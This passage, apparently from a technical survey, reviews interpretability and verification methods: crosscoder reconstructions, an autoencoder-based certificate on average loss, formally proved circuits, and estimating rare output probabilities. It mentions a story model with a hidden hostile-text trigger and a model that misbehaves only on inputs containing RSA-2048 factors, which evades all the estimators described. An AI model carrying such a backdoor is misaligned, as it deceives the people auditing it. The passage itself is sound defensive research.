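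They then deleted all but the largest feature at every neuron of one middle layer. This preserved 10% of the full reconstruction's performance with an ordinary crosscoder and 63% with a moderate penalty. A stronger penalty halved the full reconstruction's performance in that layer. Labels written by a language model were about equally accurate with and without the penalty.

The penalty reduces τ but not K. The recipe also does not fully handle attention or layer normalisation, which rescales activations between steps. Even with all features in use, the reconstructions preserved only 13% of performance in the last layer, compared with over 90% in the first.

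The interaction measure may still be useful as a warning sign, and this use does not depend on the recursion. The researchers examined a version of the story model with a hidden trigger that makes it print hostile text. Features interacted unusually strongly on the trigger and on some of the hostile output, although the crosscoder had not been trained on examples of either.

### A certificate for average loss

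Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal avoid worst-case magnification by running the model on sample text. At one layer, they replace the activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it from the 64 strongest features, and run the remaining layers as usual. They then derive a bound on the original model's average loss from the loss of this patched model, the *proxy*.

They measure loss in bits per token. If a model gives the actual next token a probability of 1/8, the loss is 3 bits. The loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the actual token a probability close to zero, so they mix the predictions with a uniform guess over the vocabulary of V tokens:

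p̃ = (1 − α)p + α/V.

The loss can then vary by at most

Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α).

With 95% confidence, the model's true average loss is at most the sum of four terms:

- *Proxy loss*: the proxy's average loss on N test sequences, using only features that were active somewhere in a separate calibration text.
- *Reconstruction gap*: the average absolute difference between the losses of the model and the proxy.
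- *Missing features*: Δ times the share of test cases that need a feature the calibration text never activated.
- *Sampling slack*: Δ(2√(ln 60 / 2N) + √(ln 120 / 2N)), which allows for an unrepresentative sample.

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The experiments use α = 0.5, so Δ is 15.6 bits, and 10,000 samples leave a slack of about 0.69 bits per token. With lighter smoothing (α = 0.1), the slack would be 0.83 bits.

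The third term is narrower than its name suggests, because it counts only features that are in the dictionary but did not appear in the calibration text. If the autoencoder has no feature for a concept, that concept can affect the result only through the reconstruction gap. For Llama-3-8B, using eight times as much calibration text with the same autoencoder cut the share of affected cases from 24.7% to 0.3%.

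Layer 30 gave the best result of the eight layers tested in Llama-3-8B. The table shows the terms that add up to its certificate with 10,000 samples.

| Term | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| Proxy loss | 6.206 |
| Reconstruction gap | 0.915 |
| Missing features | 0.049 |
| Sampling slack | 0.748 |
| Certificate | 7.92 |

Testing the model directly on the same samples gives a much better bound of 5.50 bits. The model's measured loss is 5.29 bits, and the slack is smaller because there is only one quantity to estimate. The certificate also counts the extra loss from the autoencoder twice. The proxy's loss is about 0.92 bits higher than the model's, and the reconstruction gap adds nearly the same amount again.

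Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that testing the model directly gives a tighter bound. They ask whether the autoencoder preserves enough of the model's predictive behaviour to support any guarantee about the model. They consider it sufficient if the certificate is non-vacuous, meaning lower than the loss of a uniform guess (15.6 bits for GPT-2 and 17.0 for Llama).

This threshold is easy to meet, because a uniform guess treats "the" and the rarest token in the vocabulary as equally likely. At layer 20 of Llama, the certificate is 12.6 bits with 450,000 samples, which counts as non-vacuous, but the proxy agrees with the model on the most likely next token only 36% of the time. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how a situation continues, the model scores 63.4%, the layer-20 proxy 44.1%, and random guessing 25%. Even at layer 30, the proxy chooses a different token from the model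 in a third of cases. The reconstruction gap and these direct comparisons are more informative about an autoencoder than whether its certificate is non-vacuous.

Average loss is also a poor measure of rare failures. Suppose a model fails disastrously on one sequence in a million. Even if its loss on that sequence rises by the full 17 bits, the average rises by only 0.000017 bits. The slack alone is over 40,000 times larger than that. Some harmful answers would not raise the loss at all, since the loss measures how well a model predicts existing text. The bound also holds only for text from the same source as the samples. It stayed non-vacuous when the researchers replaced 15% of the tokens at random, but became vacuous when all the tokens were random.

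### Circuits that provably match the network

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components thought to produce a certain behaviour. To test one, researchers keep its components running and *patch* all the others, replacing their activations with, for example, zeros or their average values. If the output barely changes, they consider the circuit a good explanation. They usually check this on a finite list of inputs.

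Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace these checks with proofs. Let f(x) be the network's score for the correct label, and let f_C(x; v) be the circuit's score when the other components have the fixed values v. The first guarantee concerns a region of inputs:

|f_C(x; v) − f(x)| ≤ t for every x in the region.

The second keeps the image x fixed and varies the replaced activations:

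|f_C(x; v(x′)) − f(x)| ≤ t for every x′ in the region,

where v(x′) stands for the values that the other components take when the network processes x′. Each set of replaced values is therefore one that an actual input produces, although the mixture of activations from x and x′ may not be reachable.

To prove either guarantee, Hadad and colleagues combine the network and the circuit into one larger network and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their scores. Ladner and Althoff's proofs about sparse autoencoders use a similar construction. The search for a circuit starts from the full network and removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the smaller circuit still matches.

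The table compares the resulting circuits with circuits found by checking only sample images. "Holds" is the share of these sample-based circuits that also satisfy the first guarantee over the whole region.

| Task | Components in network | Radius of region | Sample-based: size | Sample-based: holds | Proved: size | Proved: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
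| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sample-based search took well under a second, but more than half of its circuits failed under some nearly invisible pixel changes. Adding one to three components on average made the match provable. Circuits found by setting the other components to zero or to their averages satisfied the second guarantee in only 33% to 63% of cases.

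These networks are very small: the digit classifier has about 10,500 parameters. Each region consists of norm balls around three images. Widening the region also makes the circuit less useful as an explanation. When the radius for digits grew from 0.01 to 0.05, the average circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons, so it excluded only about two.

A circuit can match the network's score for the correct label, within the tolerance t, and still give a different answer. For digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, t is 2, and the guarantee does not limit the scores of the other labels. If the correct label leads by 1 in the network, another label may win in the circuit. Hadad and colleagues also tested a different condition on digits, under which the correct label must keep at least half of its lead over the runner-up. This condition was easier to meet than the tolerance of 2. It held for 73%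 of sample-based circuits instead of 19%, and the proved circuits needed 12.0 neurons on average instead of 15.8.

In principle, a proved circuit could be a simpler substitute for the network, and a property of the circuit would also hold for the network after allowing for the tolerance. At present this saves no verification work, because proving that the two match requires the verifier to handle the full network and the circuit together, which is harder than checking the network alone. The proof makes the circuit a more trustworthy explanation, but it would save work only if it could support many later proofs about the circuit.

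### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Because worst-case errors compound so quickly, Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for estimates of what typically happens. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a problem where such estimates would be valuable. The task is to estimate how likely a model is to produce a particular output, given a precise distribution of inputs, when that output is too rare to show up in a random sample.

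The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight distributions of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal digits. The event was a chosen token becoming the model's top prediction. For each model and distribution, the researchers ran the model about 4.3 billion times to find the tokens' true probabilities, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs, too few to expect even one occurrence of the event.

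*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution in which the event is common, then corrects for the change. Suppose the event requires a certain token at each of three positions, and each of these tokens has a probability of 1/1,000. The event's true probability is 10⁻⁹. If we raise each token's probability to 1/2, the event occurs in one sample out of eight on average. Each occurrence gets a weight of (0.001/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹, so the average matches the true probability of 10⁻⁹. In practice nobody knows the right tokens in advance, so the method uses gradients to look for them.

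*Activation extrapolation* fits a probability distribution to the model's activations or output scores on ordinary samples, then calculates how often that distribution would produce the event. It does not need to find an input that triggers the event. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each final activation into two parts and assumes the parts are independent, so it can combine any first part with any second part. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

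Assuming independence can make the estimated probability far too low. If the event requires an extreme value in both parts, and each extreme occurs once in 10,000 samples, the assumption gives a probability of 10⁻⁸. But if the two extremes always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁴.

Both approaches outperformed random sampling, and importance sampling tended to outperform extrapolation. Wu and Hilton are still more interested in extrapolation and similar methods. Importance sampling works only if a search can find inputs that cause the output, and developers could already use those inputs for adversarial training. If a method can estimate the probability without finding such an input, developers could also train the model to lower that estimate.

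Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, qualify the ranking. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of exactly zero. The earlier scoring rule cannot handle zeros, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer who needs an estimate does not have.

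Parulekar and Liu introduced a scoring rule that accepts zeros, and a new method that approaches the event in stages. The method starts with activations from ordinary inputs, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. A probability of 10⁻⁹ can then be broken into nine steps with a probability of 1/10 each, which are easy to estimate.

Under a score that weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. Under a score that penalized underestimates severely, extrapolation won because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating is usually safer in an audit of catastrophic risks, but a tendency to overestimate in these tests does not make the estimates upper bounds. The staged method relies on an assumed distribution of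 activations, and Parulekar and Liu trace some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the extremes, where there is the least data to check it.

All of these methods would fail on the model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. A search will not find the factors, so importance sampling returns zero. The activation that acts as the switch is zero in every ordinary sample, so a distribution fitted to those samples does not reveal it. An estimate calculated from the weights might detect the switch. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method that estimates the probability of rare outputs without any samples, but it applies to wide networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs, not to trained language models.
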